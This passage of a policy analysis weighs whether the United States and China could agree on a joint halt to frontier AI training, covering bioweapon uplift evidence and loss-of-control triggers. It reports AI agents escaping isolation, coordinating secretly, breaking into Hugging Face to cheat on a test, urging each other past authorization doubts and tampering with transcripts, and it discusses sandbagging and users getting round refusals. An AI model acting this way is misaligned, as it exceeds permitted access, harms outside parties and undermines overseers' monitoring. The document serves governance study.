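It is hard to test whether public opinion influences the Chinese government on AI, because that requires an issue on which the two disagree, and these surveys mostly show agreement. The public wants regulation, which the government provides, and few respondents want a pause, which the government has not proposed. Corvino and Li suggest that China's unclear stance on AI risk might partly reflect lower concern among its people. The influence could just as easily run from the government to the public, since state media shape what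 people hear about AI.

The KPMG results at least suggest that Chinese leaders are under little public pressure to change their AI policy. Most respondents in China considered existing safeguards sufficient, and most had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. In the United States, at least half had little confidence in their government to do so. Chinese leaders could probably agree to a halt or refuse one without much public opposition. Job losses were at or near the top of Chinese respondents' concerns, so pressure may grow if those losses become severe, but it would be pressure to protect employment.

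### A survey that would settle more

None of these surveys used the same question about catastrophe with representative samples in both countries. A survey that did would need to have interviewers visit people who are not online and to run during the same weeks in both countries.

Its questions should describe events and avoid words such as "safety". For example, "How likely is it that in the next ten years a terrorist group uses AI to make a weapon that kills more than 100,000 people?" would work in either language. A second question could describe an AI that nobody can shut down. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) is a useful model. It asked for the likelihood of extinction within a decade or two on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and asked separately whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.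 The slider for likelihood started at 0, which should be changed because it may have pulled answers down.

The survey should then ask respondents whether they would want their country to stop training its most advanced AI if inspectors had confirmed that the other country had stopped, and whether they would want it to stop if the other country carried on. The two answers correspond to the two inequalities in the game model. A large difference between them would mean that people need assurance about the rival more than convincing about the danger.

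A list experiment could reduce the effect of political caution on survey answers. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as support for stopping the country's most advanced AI projects. Nobody has to reveal a view on any single statement. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, the difference of 0.4 suggests that about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. These estimates are imprecise, so the samples would need to be much larger than 1,000.

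The organisers could survey experts by sampling authors from the same conferences, grouping them by the country where they work and asking how familiar they are with the main arguments about AI risk. Repeating the survey after a serious incident would show whether fears in the two countries rise together. The officials who would decide on a halt are the hardest group to reach, and few would say in a survey how much they expect to gain by continuing frontier training alone.

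## Would a state gain from AI that helps terrorists build mass-casualty weapons?

Of all the dangers in the two governments' published documents, help with mass-casualty weapons is the one on which their concerns match most closely, and Bessent has named non-state actors as a shared worry. The argument that it passes the mutual-fear test has three premises:

- Both countries are targets of terrorism.
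- Both already have nuclear weapons, so neither needs a biological or chemical arsenal to deter the other.
- AI that spreads the ability to make such weapons therefore exposes both to attack and gives neither an advantage.

If all three hold, L in the two-state model is very large, and this danger adds almost nothing to g, the gain from continuing alone.

### How far the two countries share the danger

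Both countries have suffered terrorist attacks at home. The worst in the United States came in September 2001, and in 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at China's Kunming railway station. Terrorists can use either country's technology. University of Cambridge researchers found that militants of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI, partly to design explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A careless AI release in one country could therefore arm people who go on to attack the other, although explosives are far less destructive than a pandemic.

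How far the harm spreads depends on the weapon. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A distant government would fear such an attack only to the extent that its own cities might be next. A contagious pathogen is different because nobody can reliably control where it spreads. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans and led the Chinese authorities to lock down entire cities, so both governments know how much harm a pandemic can do. The claim that both would lose is strongest for contagious diseases and weaker for nerve agents and toxins, although official documents usually list all three together.

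The chance of such an attack is harder to estimate. Successful biological attacks are very rare, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, and people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources to do so. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that an attacker must complete a long chain of difficult steps, and that AI substantially helps with only the first, research and planning. If there were seven steps, each with an even chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

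The same arithmetic can also make AI look more dangerous. If AI made one of the seven steps certain, the overall chance would double to about 1.6 per cent. If it raised the chance at every step from 50 to 60 per cent, the overall chance would more than triple, to about 2.8 per cent. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with practical laboratory work as well as planning.

### What the evidence says about uplift

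By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This did not establish whether a beginner could turn that knowledge into laboratory results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory without human guidance on five tasks that resembled stages in building a virus.

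Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce this difference (P = 0.759).

AI may still have helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

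The trial was too small to narrow that range. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the team that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. A rough calculation suggests that researchers would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling when success is this rare.

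Other researchers have tested similar knowledge without laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on difficult virology questions. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives approximate figures for a broader study in which participants did biology tasks on computers.

| Test | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (Hindustan Times) | Experts, 22% | Novices, 28% | 55–61% |
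| Computer-based biology tasks (*Novice Uplift?*) | Novices, about 5% | Novices, about 17% | – |
| Core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Novices, 6.6% | Novices, 5.2% | – |

AI clearly helped novices on the computer-based tasks, and on the virology questions the latest models alone did much better than novices using AI. In the laboratory, the benefit to novices mostly disappeared. One reason is that hands-on skill is hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But researchers from SecureBio and RAND who read the participants' conversations with the models also found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Developers can probably correct wrong advice more easily than they can teach manual skill through a chatbot, so the trial offers limited reassurance about later models.

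Later evaluations point to greater capability, but the strongest evidence of danger concerns what the models know. The evaluations do not measure what beginners can do in a laboratory, and the best evidence on that dates from mid-2025. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. In April 2026 biosecurity experts told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed help with weaponising pathogens. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the companies said the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Experts also said an attack would still require significant expertise.

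Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A real attempt would be harder because it would require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which their participants did not have to do. Newer models and more practised users would make it easier.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses two thresholds for this danger. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* describes the key idea as helping non-experts with weapons that others have already developed. The second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Since May 2026, a model reaches it only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development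 of such a weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

What a state could gain differs greatly between the two thresholds. The United States and China have many trained biologists and chemists, so a model that could tutor beginners would add little to any weapons programme they chose to run and would mainly help people outside government. A model that could replace the world's best specialists might give even a major power something it lacked, such as an agent for which its rival had no vaccine or test. A state might also hope to vaccinate its own population first, although a large vaccination campaign would be hard to hide and the pathogen might change as it spread.

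Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. According to Webull, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was acting as though its models had crossed CB-1, the lower threshold, but did not claim that they could replace the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons. If a treaty required a halt at CB-1 and accepted this precautionary judgement as proof, it would already have stopped frontier training in the United States and China.

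The upper threshold is less settled. Before the May revision, CB-2 covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. About two weeks after the revision, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached CB-2. It admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording. Anthropic called the revision a clarification and says on its policy page that the new version better tracks the danger it is worried about. That may be right, but two rival governments couldn't rely on a trigger that a company can redefine as its models approach it.

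### Would either state want the weapons?

The historical evidence for the second premise, that nuclear powers don't need biological weapons, is mixed. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme in 1969, when the country had a vast nuclear arsenal. But the Soviet Union, which also had a vast nuclear arsenal, secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

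The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work on pathogens for protective and other peaceful purposes. It has no inspectorate. Its members spent years negotiating a verification system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch determined violators and could expose biodefence and commercial secrets. An agreement on AI evaluations would face the same objections, since inspectors would need to see how well a model handles the most sensitive biology.

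Inspectors would also struggle to establish what a laboratory was for. Biopreparat, the main civilian front for the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's overall purpose, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An inspector reading such researchers' conversations with an AI might not discover that purpose.

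The United States and China both say they comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, and each accuses the other of suspicious work. In its compliance reports, the US State Department has raised concerns about Chinese research with possible weapons uses and said that the United States lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the offensive programme that American officials believe it once had. China denies ever having had such a programme. In March 2022 Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, demanded that Washington account for its military biological activities at home and abroad, including laboratories in Ukraine, and accused it of blocking verification. The UN's disarmament chief said she was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

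These accusations don't show that either state has an offensive programme now, and some of them may be propaganda. But if officials even partly believe them, they must suspect that the rival would want an AI able to design novel agents and would be tempted to keep developing one during a halt. In the two-state model, this suspicion lowers q, the chance that the rival really stops.

Anthropic's September 2026 report offers some evidence of demand. It describes five cases of researchers, most with some state connection, using Claude for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one case, Claude refused requests from a platform for life scientists, including some linked to military institutions, and the platform sent those requests to a competitor's more permissive model. In another, Claude took about an hour to draft a user's complete grant application for research on dangerous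 viruses. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic did not name the countries and does not claim that the researchers intended harm, so the cases aren't evidence against China or any other particular state. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, goes further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling the findings examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The published details don't establish that. For the mutual-fear test, however, a state can gain something without hostile intentions. Researchers with state backing went to some trouble to get expert-level help, so they evidently valued it, whether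 they wanted vaccines, weapons or a successful grant application.

Vaccines and drugs also weaken the third premise. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information used to create a biological weapon is also used to create an antidote or vaccine. A state that stopped training would give up some medical gains while its rival might continue. Those gains belong in g even if the state has no interest in weapons. They are probably small for a model that can only tutor beginners in established methods and much larger for one that can replace leading specialists.

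### Whether a release rule would be enough

A government that mainly fears terrorists can try to keep dangerous models out of their hands without stopping training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already block suspicious requests with classifiers and vet users who want advanced biological capabilities. A US-China release rule could require developers to test a model before release, restrict its most dangerous capabilities to vetted users and keep its trained parameters private if it crossed a threshold. Legitimate researchers would keep much of the benefit.

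The two-state model shows why such a rule could weaken the case for a halt. Suppose L is 100, g is 10 and p, the chance that one country's programme leads to a catastrophe, is 0.15. A state expects to lose 15 by continuing alone and gain only 10, so it would rather halt with its rival. Now suppose a release rule in both countries prevents two-thirds of the danger. The expected loss falls to 5, and the state would rather continue under the rule. With these invented numbers, any rule that prevents more than a third of the danger would remove the case for a halt.

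A release rule is also easier to verify than a limit on training, because anyone can see when a developer publishes an open-weight model, whereas a developer can train one in secret. Governments can also add protections beyond the models. RAND recommends several layers of defence, including restricting access, screening orders for materials, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. New American rules for ordering synthetic DNA drew tempered praise from biosecurity experts, according to a Science article that Homeland Security Newswire listed in November 2026.

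A halt to frontier training would also miss part of the danger, because specialised biology models can be far smaller and less generally capable than frontier models. A relatively small AI model trained on genetic data can already help design new viruses that infect bacteria. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots currently have a relatively limited effect on biological risk. Specialised biology models are the greater long-term worry, according to a summary of a New York Times analysis by the Greek news site Enikos. An agreement covering biology would probably need a much lower computing threshold for these models, as Biden's reporting rule had.

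### When controls on release fail

Advocates of a halt can reply that a developer has to keep a model secure for as long as the model exists. Thieves who copy its trained parameters can run it without the developer's account checks and remove its refusals with further training. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can do the same without stealing them, and in either case nobody can recall the copies.

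Users can get round safeguards without stealing anything. In the study of computer-based biology tasks, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the platform that bypassed Claude's refusals, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used a competitor's model, which is perhaps more worrying because the most permissive developer in either country could undermine everyone else's restrictions.

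Developers can also leave safeguards off by mistake. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractor platforms for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors who vetted these people couldn't have screened out even a CB-1 threat actor. A release rule would need outside checks, since this lapse happened at a company that takes the danger unusually seriously.

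Distillation can also get around the controls. A developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one, copying some of its abilities without obtaining its parameters. Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation of Claude by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not transfer to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the finding matters for a release rule. Even if a developer never published a dangerous model, rivals might reproduce some of its abilities and publish the copy.

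These failures support a release rule with better security at least as strongly as they support a halt. Existing models would still need protection during a halt. But a halt would stop developers from making more capable models that could later leak, and would give both countries time to improve security, screen DNA orders and stockpile vaccines. This could help considerably if leaks are likely and the next generation of models would be much more dangerous. If current models already give terrorists enough help, a halt would come too late to prevent most of the harm.

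### The version that passes the test

AI that helps people without specialist training make known contagious pathogens passes the mutual-fear test, if that capability is considered on its own. Both states would lose from an outbreak, and help aimed at beginners would give neither much that it lacks. Similar help with chemical weapons or toxins also offers a state little, but the shared loss is smaller because the harm stays closer to the attack. Help with novel agents may be more frightening, but it fails the test because a state might want it for biodefence, medicine or weapons, and neither government could easily tell which of these the other had in mind.

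Even the novice version justifies a halt only if pL still exceeds g after accounting for release controls, where g includes everything else the two countries expect from frontier training. The trigger would therefore need two conditions. First, testers would have to show that the model, with its safeguards off, gave beginners substantial help with laboratory work beyond what the internet offers. Second, the parties would have to find that release controls could not keep such models from terrorists, for example because someone had stolen the parameters or because developers were publishing comparable models and neither government could stop them. If only the first condition held, the two governments would do better to restrict release and let training continue.

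The first condition would be slow to establish. The 2025 trial ended in August, and by the time its results appeared the following February, the companies already had newer models. The negotiators could accept faster evidence, such as scores on virology questions or the judgement of a panel of experts, but scores have so far predicted poorly what beginners achieve in a laboratory. Requiring a full trial would make a mistaken halt less likely, though it would also let training continue for months while the testers worked.

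## Do both governments fear losing control of AI for the same reasons?

A government might want a novel pathogen or a cyberweapon, but it would probably have little use for an AI system that ignores its orders. That makes loss of control seem like an ideal trigger for a joint halt. If an American system stopped obeying its operators, the United States would lose a tool without China gaining one. The damage would also be hard to contain within one country, because an AI agent can reach almost any computer on the internet. In 2026 OpenAI's agents turned up on a German programmers' website and in Hugging Face's systems, and Australia said one had breached a government health data portal, as VOA reported.

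The argument's weak point is that a state may gain a great deal from an AI in the months before it escapes, though it gains nothing afterward, and nobody can tell in advance whether a given system will escape.

### The capabilities that come first

Halting training after an AI is out of control would be too late, because it would not stop a system already running on other people's machines. Negotiators would need an earlier trigger. The obvious candidates are autonomous replication, deception of overseers and automated AI research. The IDAIS red lines cover all three in some form.

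Autonomous replication means that a system copies itself to outside machines and keeps running there, so shutting down the original no longer stops it. This requires some skills that system administrators use routinely, such as finding spare machines, getting access to them and keeping software running, and companies want to sell agents with those skills. Testing for each skill separately would catch many useful products, so the trigger would have to refer to the whole sequence of steps.

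Some evidence now suggests that AI agents are inclined to deceive their overseers. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports METR's finding that at least a fifth of the agents in the incident were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, which supervisors read afterwards. None of them alerted a human. Deception also makes the evidence about the other capabilities less reliable. A developer that can't trust its transcripts can't be sure whether a model that failed a replication test was unable to pass or failed on purpose.

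Automated AI research is much harder to give up because it would speed up all other AI work, which may make it the most valuable capability of all. In automated research, AI systems propose experiments, write and run the code, interpret the results and use them to build a better model. People worry that each generation of models could arrive before anyone had understood the last one, and that a model that worked against its operators could influence its successors.

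Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 100 and the gain from continuing alone is 15. A state that is sure its rival will stop should halt if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 15 per cent. If automated research triples the gain to 45, that threshold rises to 45 per cent. Automated research may well raise the danger too, and a state that thought it had raised the chance of catastrophe to 50 per cent would still halt. However, officials would see the gain in their own laboratories every week, while they would have to judge most of the added danger from arguments alone.

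Faster research would also make cheating more dangerous for the other side. If inspectors need six months to discover that a rival is still training, the rival gets six months ahead at today's pace, but the equivalent of eighteen months ahead if research is going three times as fast. In the model this raises s, so each state needs more assurance before it stops.

The two governments would also have to agree on how much automation of AI research should trigger a halt. Automation has no obvious starting point, because programmers hand over some of the coding to AI, then most of it, then the choice of small experiments. Each government would want the threshold set just above the level its own laboratories had reached.

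### Equal dread and unequal odds

Two governments can fear the same outcome equally and still disagree about a halt. Under the 15 per cent threshold, a government that estimates the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent stops training and one that estimates it at 5 per cent continues, even though both put the loss at 100. Official warnings that AI might compete with humanity for control are evidence of how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be, but very little evidence of how likely it thinks one is.

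The two governments could agree about the technology and still disagree about the chance of catastrophe, because they may differ in how much they trust their own engineers to contain a dangerous system. Suppose both put the chance that frontier training produces a system that works against its operators at one in four. If one government believes its developers would contain only one such system in five, it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. The other would put it at 5 per cent if it believes its developers would contain four in five.

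There is only indirect evidence of how confident each government is that it can understand and control AI. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared in 2024, the Americans were more optimistic about methods for making AI decisions understandable, while Chinese officials and companies treated the opacity of AI as an inherent problem. SenseTime, a Chinese company, wrote of an "interpretability risk". This suggests somewhat more American confidence, though American officials conceded a year later that frontier systems are poorly understood. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also sounded doubtful. He wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

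A trigger is better judged by the estimate of danger each government would have after the event than by its estimate today, because the event would itself be new evidence. If a sceptical government puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and would agree to halt at 15 per cent, its odds would have to increase by a factor of about 3.4, from 1:19 to 3:17. By Bayes' rule, which gives how far evidence should shift a belief, the government should change its mind if the event is at least 3.4 times as likely in a programme heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

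The two governments could agree on a trigger in advance without agreeing on how worried to be now. The more sceptical one might even sign readily, because it expects never to have to stop. But the agreement could fail if the event occurs and that government explains it away. A good trigger therefore needs to be an event that both would see as strong evidence of danger. The incidents of 2026 offer a chance to see how each side interprets such an event.

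### What the agents did in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws, run with weaker safeguards than the company's public products have. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to reach the internet and each other. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face, looking for help with their test.

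The agents were apparently cheating on the test, with no plan to seize power. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they thought the grading was stricter than it was, so the intrusion did not raise their scores. Some noticed that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. When one agent paused over this, another told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline.

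The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but this was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop them once it understood what was happening. Reaching that understanding took alarmingly long. A team at the company saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

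The case for a halt depends heavily on whether poor security or OpenAI's training methods caused the incident. If the cause was security, the remedy is better isolation, and training can continue. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, had failed as much as security had. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents became increasingly likely to probe forbidden systems and communicate without permission, and training then rewarded some of this behaviour. The incident is therefore connected to training, unlike many proposed red lines.

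The evidence for the connection comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The suspect training took place in the weeks before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations to examine, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

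OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model's parameters and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. It also said it would pace capability development when its safeguards needed time to catch up. The incident therefore delayed frontier training, but only at one company, which set its own terms.

Other laboratories have since reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got past the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment in August 2026. That incident was similar but much smaller, and because it happened in a foreign government's test, it reveals little about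 how readily Chinese developers report incidents in their own laboratories.

The number of disclosures from each country is a poor measure of the number of incidents there. A company that runs few demanding tests, or doesn't keep and read its agents' transcripts, will have less to disclose. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If OpenAI is right, Chinese laboratories will face the same problem, and Washington will need a way to hear about it.

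### Whose AI each government fears

Chinese officials took the incidents seriously, at least in public. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a long warning about the German website, where OpenAI agents had reportedly posted more than 10,000 messages in May and June. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, the ministry argued that one agent that crosses a line may be manageable, but agents that teach one another to evade detection have breached a safety boundary, and the rest can copy what one learns. The ministry also complained that the companies involved noticed the activity within weeks but did not promptly disclose it, and that similar activity reportedly appeared on another platform within months.

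The science ministry's newspaper covered the Hugging Face incident in strong but neutral language. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state outlet gave prominence to a story with so little connection to China, but noted that the coverage suggested no policy. State-led channels on the social media site Weibo treated the incident as a story about American AI, promoting hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model".

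The Chinese model was GLM-5.2, whose published parameters Hugging Face could run on its own machines. The company turned to it because American models refused to analyse the attack, apparently unable to tell a defender from an attacker. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used the model mostly to investigate the attack afterwards, not to fight it off. The experts quoted in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) concluded that openness and cooperation work better against AI risks than technological barriers. The Chinese commentators saw the incident as a reason to publish more models. Someone worried about loss of control could draw the opposite conclusion, because nobody can recall a published model.

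In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Two months later Scott Bessent made a similar claim about Chinese models on CNBC. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from mostly Chinese foreign models, and that America's best defence is for its laboratories "to continue at the frontier". His claim is hard to reconcile with the year's best-known intrusion, which came from an American company's agents. He also uses the danger as an argument against a halt.

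Each government, then, seems most worried about the other's AI. Suppose each puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent for its own programme and 20 per cent for its rival's, with the gain and loss still at 15 and 100. If both continue, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent, so each expects −24. Both would prefer a joint halt, which gives each 0, but each expects 10 from breaking it and continuing alone. Although both sincerely fear losing control and want the other to stop, they face a prisoner's dilemma unless the loss from falling behind is less than 4. They would need either reliable inspection or evidence about their own laboratories that they couldn't dismiss. More warnings about AI in general won't help them.

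After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". By contrast, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling on Congress to rein in the laboratories, urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Unlike Bessent, who blames Chinese models, she blames American companies.

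Some Americans also doubt that Beijing's fear is sincere. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy under Biden, wrote in May 2026 that China "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports his view, based on the earlier talks, that China's first priority is catching up. He was in a good position to judge those talks, though he represented one side. Guidelines that Chinese regulators issued in May weaken his case somewhat. They require developers to be able to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, and Beijing would have little reason to impose this on its own companies if it talked about control only to slow the Americans down. But a government can want obedient agents and still want to catch up. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that China will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before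 it takes meaningful action, as happened with climate policy. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing doesn't yet find the matter urgent.

### What "controllable" covers

Chinese officials can mean several things by "control", certainly including the sense closest to the one Western AI researchers use. Version 2.0 of the safety framework added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

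"Control" can also cover political order. China's standard for generative AI emphasizes political content, so a regulator working from it might call a chatbot uncontrolled because it gives people forbidden political answers, even if it does exactly what they ask. An American safety researcher would consider the same chatbot under control because it follows its users' instructions.

Control can also mean independence from foreign suppliers. The Chinese industrial policy slogan *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", refers to technology that foreigners can't cut off. ChinaTalk gives controllability and independence as reasons Chinese experts value open models that run on local machines. By this standard, even an American model that obeyed its maker perfectly would be uncontrollable from Beijing's point of view, because the maker could withdraw it.

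American usage is narrower but not very precise either. Bessent worries about uncontrollable agents, which aren't quite the same as the unpredictable systems in the *AI Action Plan*. Translation adds to the confusion. In Xinhua's English report of the Shenzhen summit, Xi warned about AI "safety risks", while in Rediff's he warned about "security risks".

Specialists in the two countries are closer in their views than the slogans suggest, and American engineers would accept nearly all of the following Chinese advice. The Chinese guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" alongside technical problems such as data poisoning. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under China's industry ministry, wants companies to restrict every agent's privileges and treat it as a potential insider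 threat. The Ministry of State Security advises people to stop an agent at once if it takes unauthorised action, and to preserve the records.

A treaty could therefore name a specific event as the trigger instead of using the word "controllable". For example, the halt might begin if an AI system gains access to computers its operators haven't authorised it to use and is still active there 24 hours after they first try to stop it. This definition would exclude a chatbot with forbidden opinions and a model that a foreign company had withdrawn.

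### Which trigger would appear early enough

The event could be something testers measure, something a developer fails to prove or something that happens in the world.

| Trigger | When it appears | Who sees it first | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability, such as replication | During training or before release | The developer's testers | The model hides its ability, or both states want the capability |
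| Failed safety demonstration | At an agreed checkpoint, before training continues | The developer and its regulator | A regulator goes easy on its own country's developers |
| Actual incident | After a system has acted | The victim or the developer | Investigators take months to establish the cause |

An incident is the hardest of these to deny, but it can take months to become public. By OpenAI's account, the first message on the agents' board dates from 12 May. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and said so publicly the next day, ten weeks after the first message. The full technical report took another five weeks. METR acknowledges that a thorough investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. If something similar happened in a Chinese laboratory, Washington might wait at least as long to learn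 of it, especially since the two governments' incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The next incident may also be harder to spot, because agents already inclined to falsify their records will presumably get better at it. One of the investigators, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called this incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

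A capability can be measured much earlier, before anyone is harmed. But the Hugging Face incident shows why the measurements may be unreliable. Most of the agents had cheated to get their answers, and many were reasoning about how the test would score them. Cheating could inflate a score enough to cause a needless halt, and the two states could miss a necessary halt if a model deliberately did badly. Automated research would be the most informative capability to measure, but neither state wants to stop training when a model reaches it.

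If a failed safety demonstration triggered the halt, the developer would have to show that it can keep its model under control, and inspectors wouldn't have to show that the model is dangerous. IDAIS put this burden on developers in 2024 and suggested they meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In a practical version, testers might stage an escape by having an agent try to reach the internet or contact other agents without permission, and the developer would have to notice and stop it within an hour. OpenAI would very probably have failed such a test in June 2026, well before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

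This trigger also works better when the two governments estimate different odds. A government that trusts its engineers should be willing to accept the trigger because it expects them to pass. If they fail, the failure is direct evidence against the belief that made the government sceptical. In the earlier example, a confident government thought its developers would contain four in five rogue systems. With a one in four chance that such a system arises, that government should want to halt if its developers turn out to contain fewer than two in five, because the chance of catastrophe then exceeds 15 per cent.

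Setting the standard is difficult. Nobody can yet prove mathematically that a frontier model is safe, so a treaty that required proof would start the halt on the day it came into force. A statistical standard is more realistic. If monitors caught every one of about 300 staged escapes, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1 in 100. But that estimate holds only if real escapes resemble staged ones, and OpenAI's agents found routes that its staff had not anticipated.

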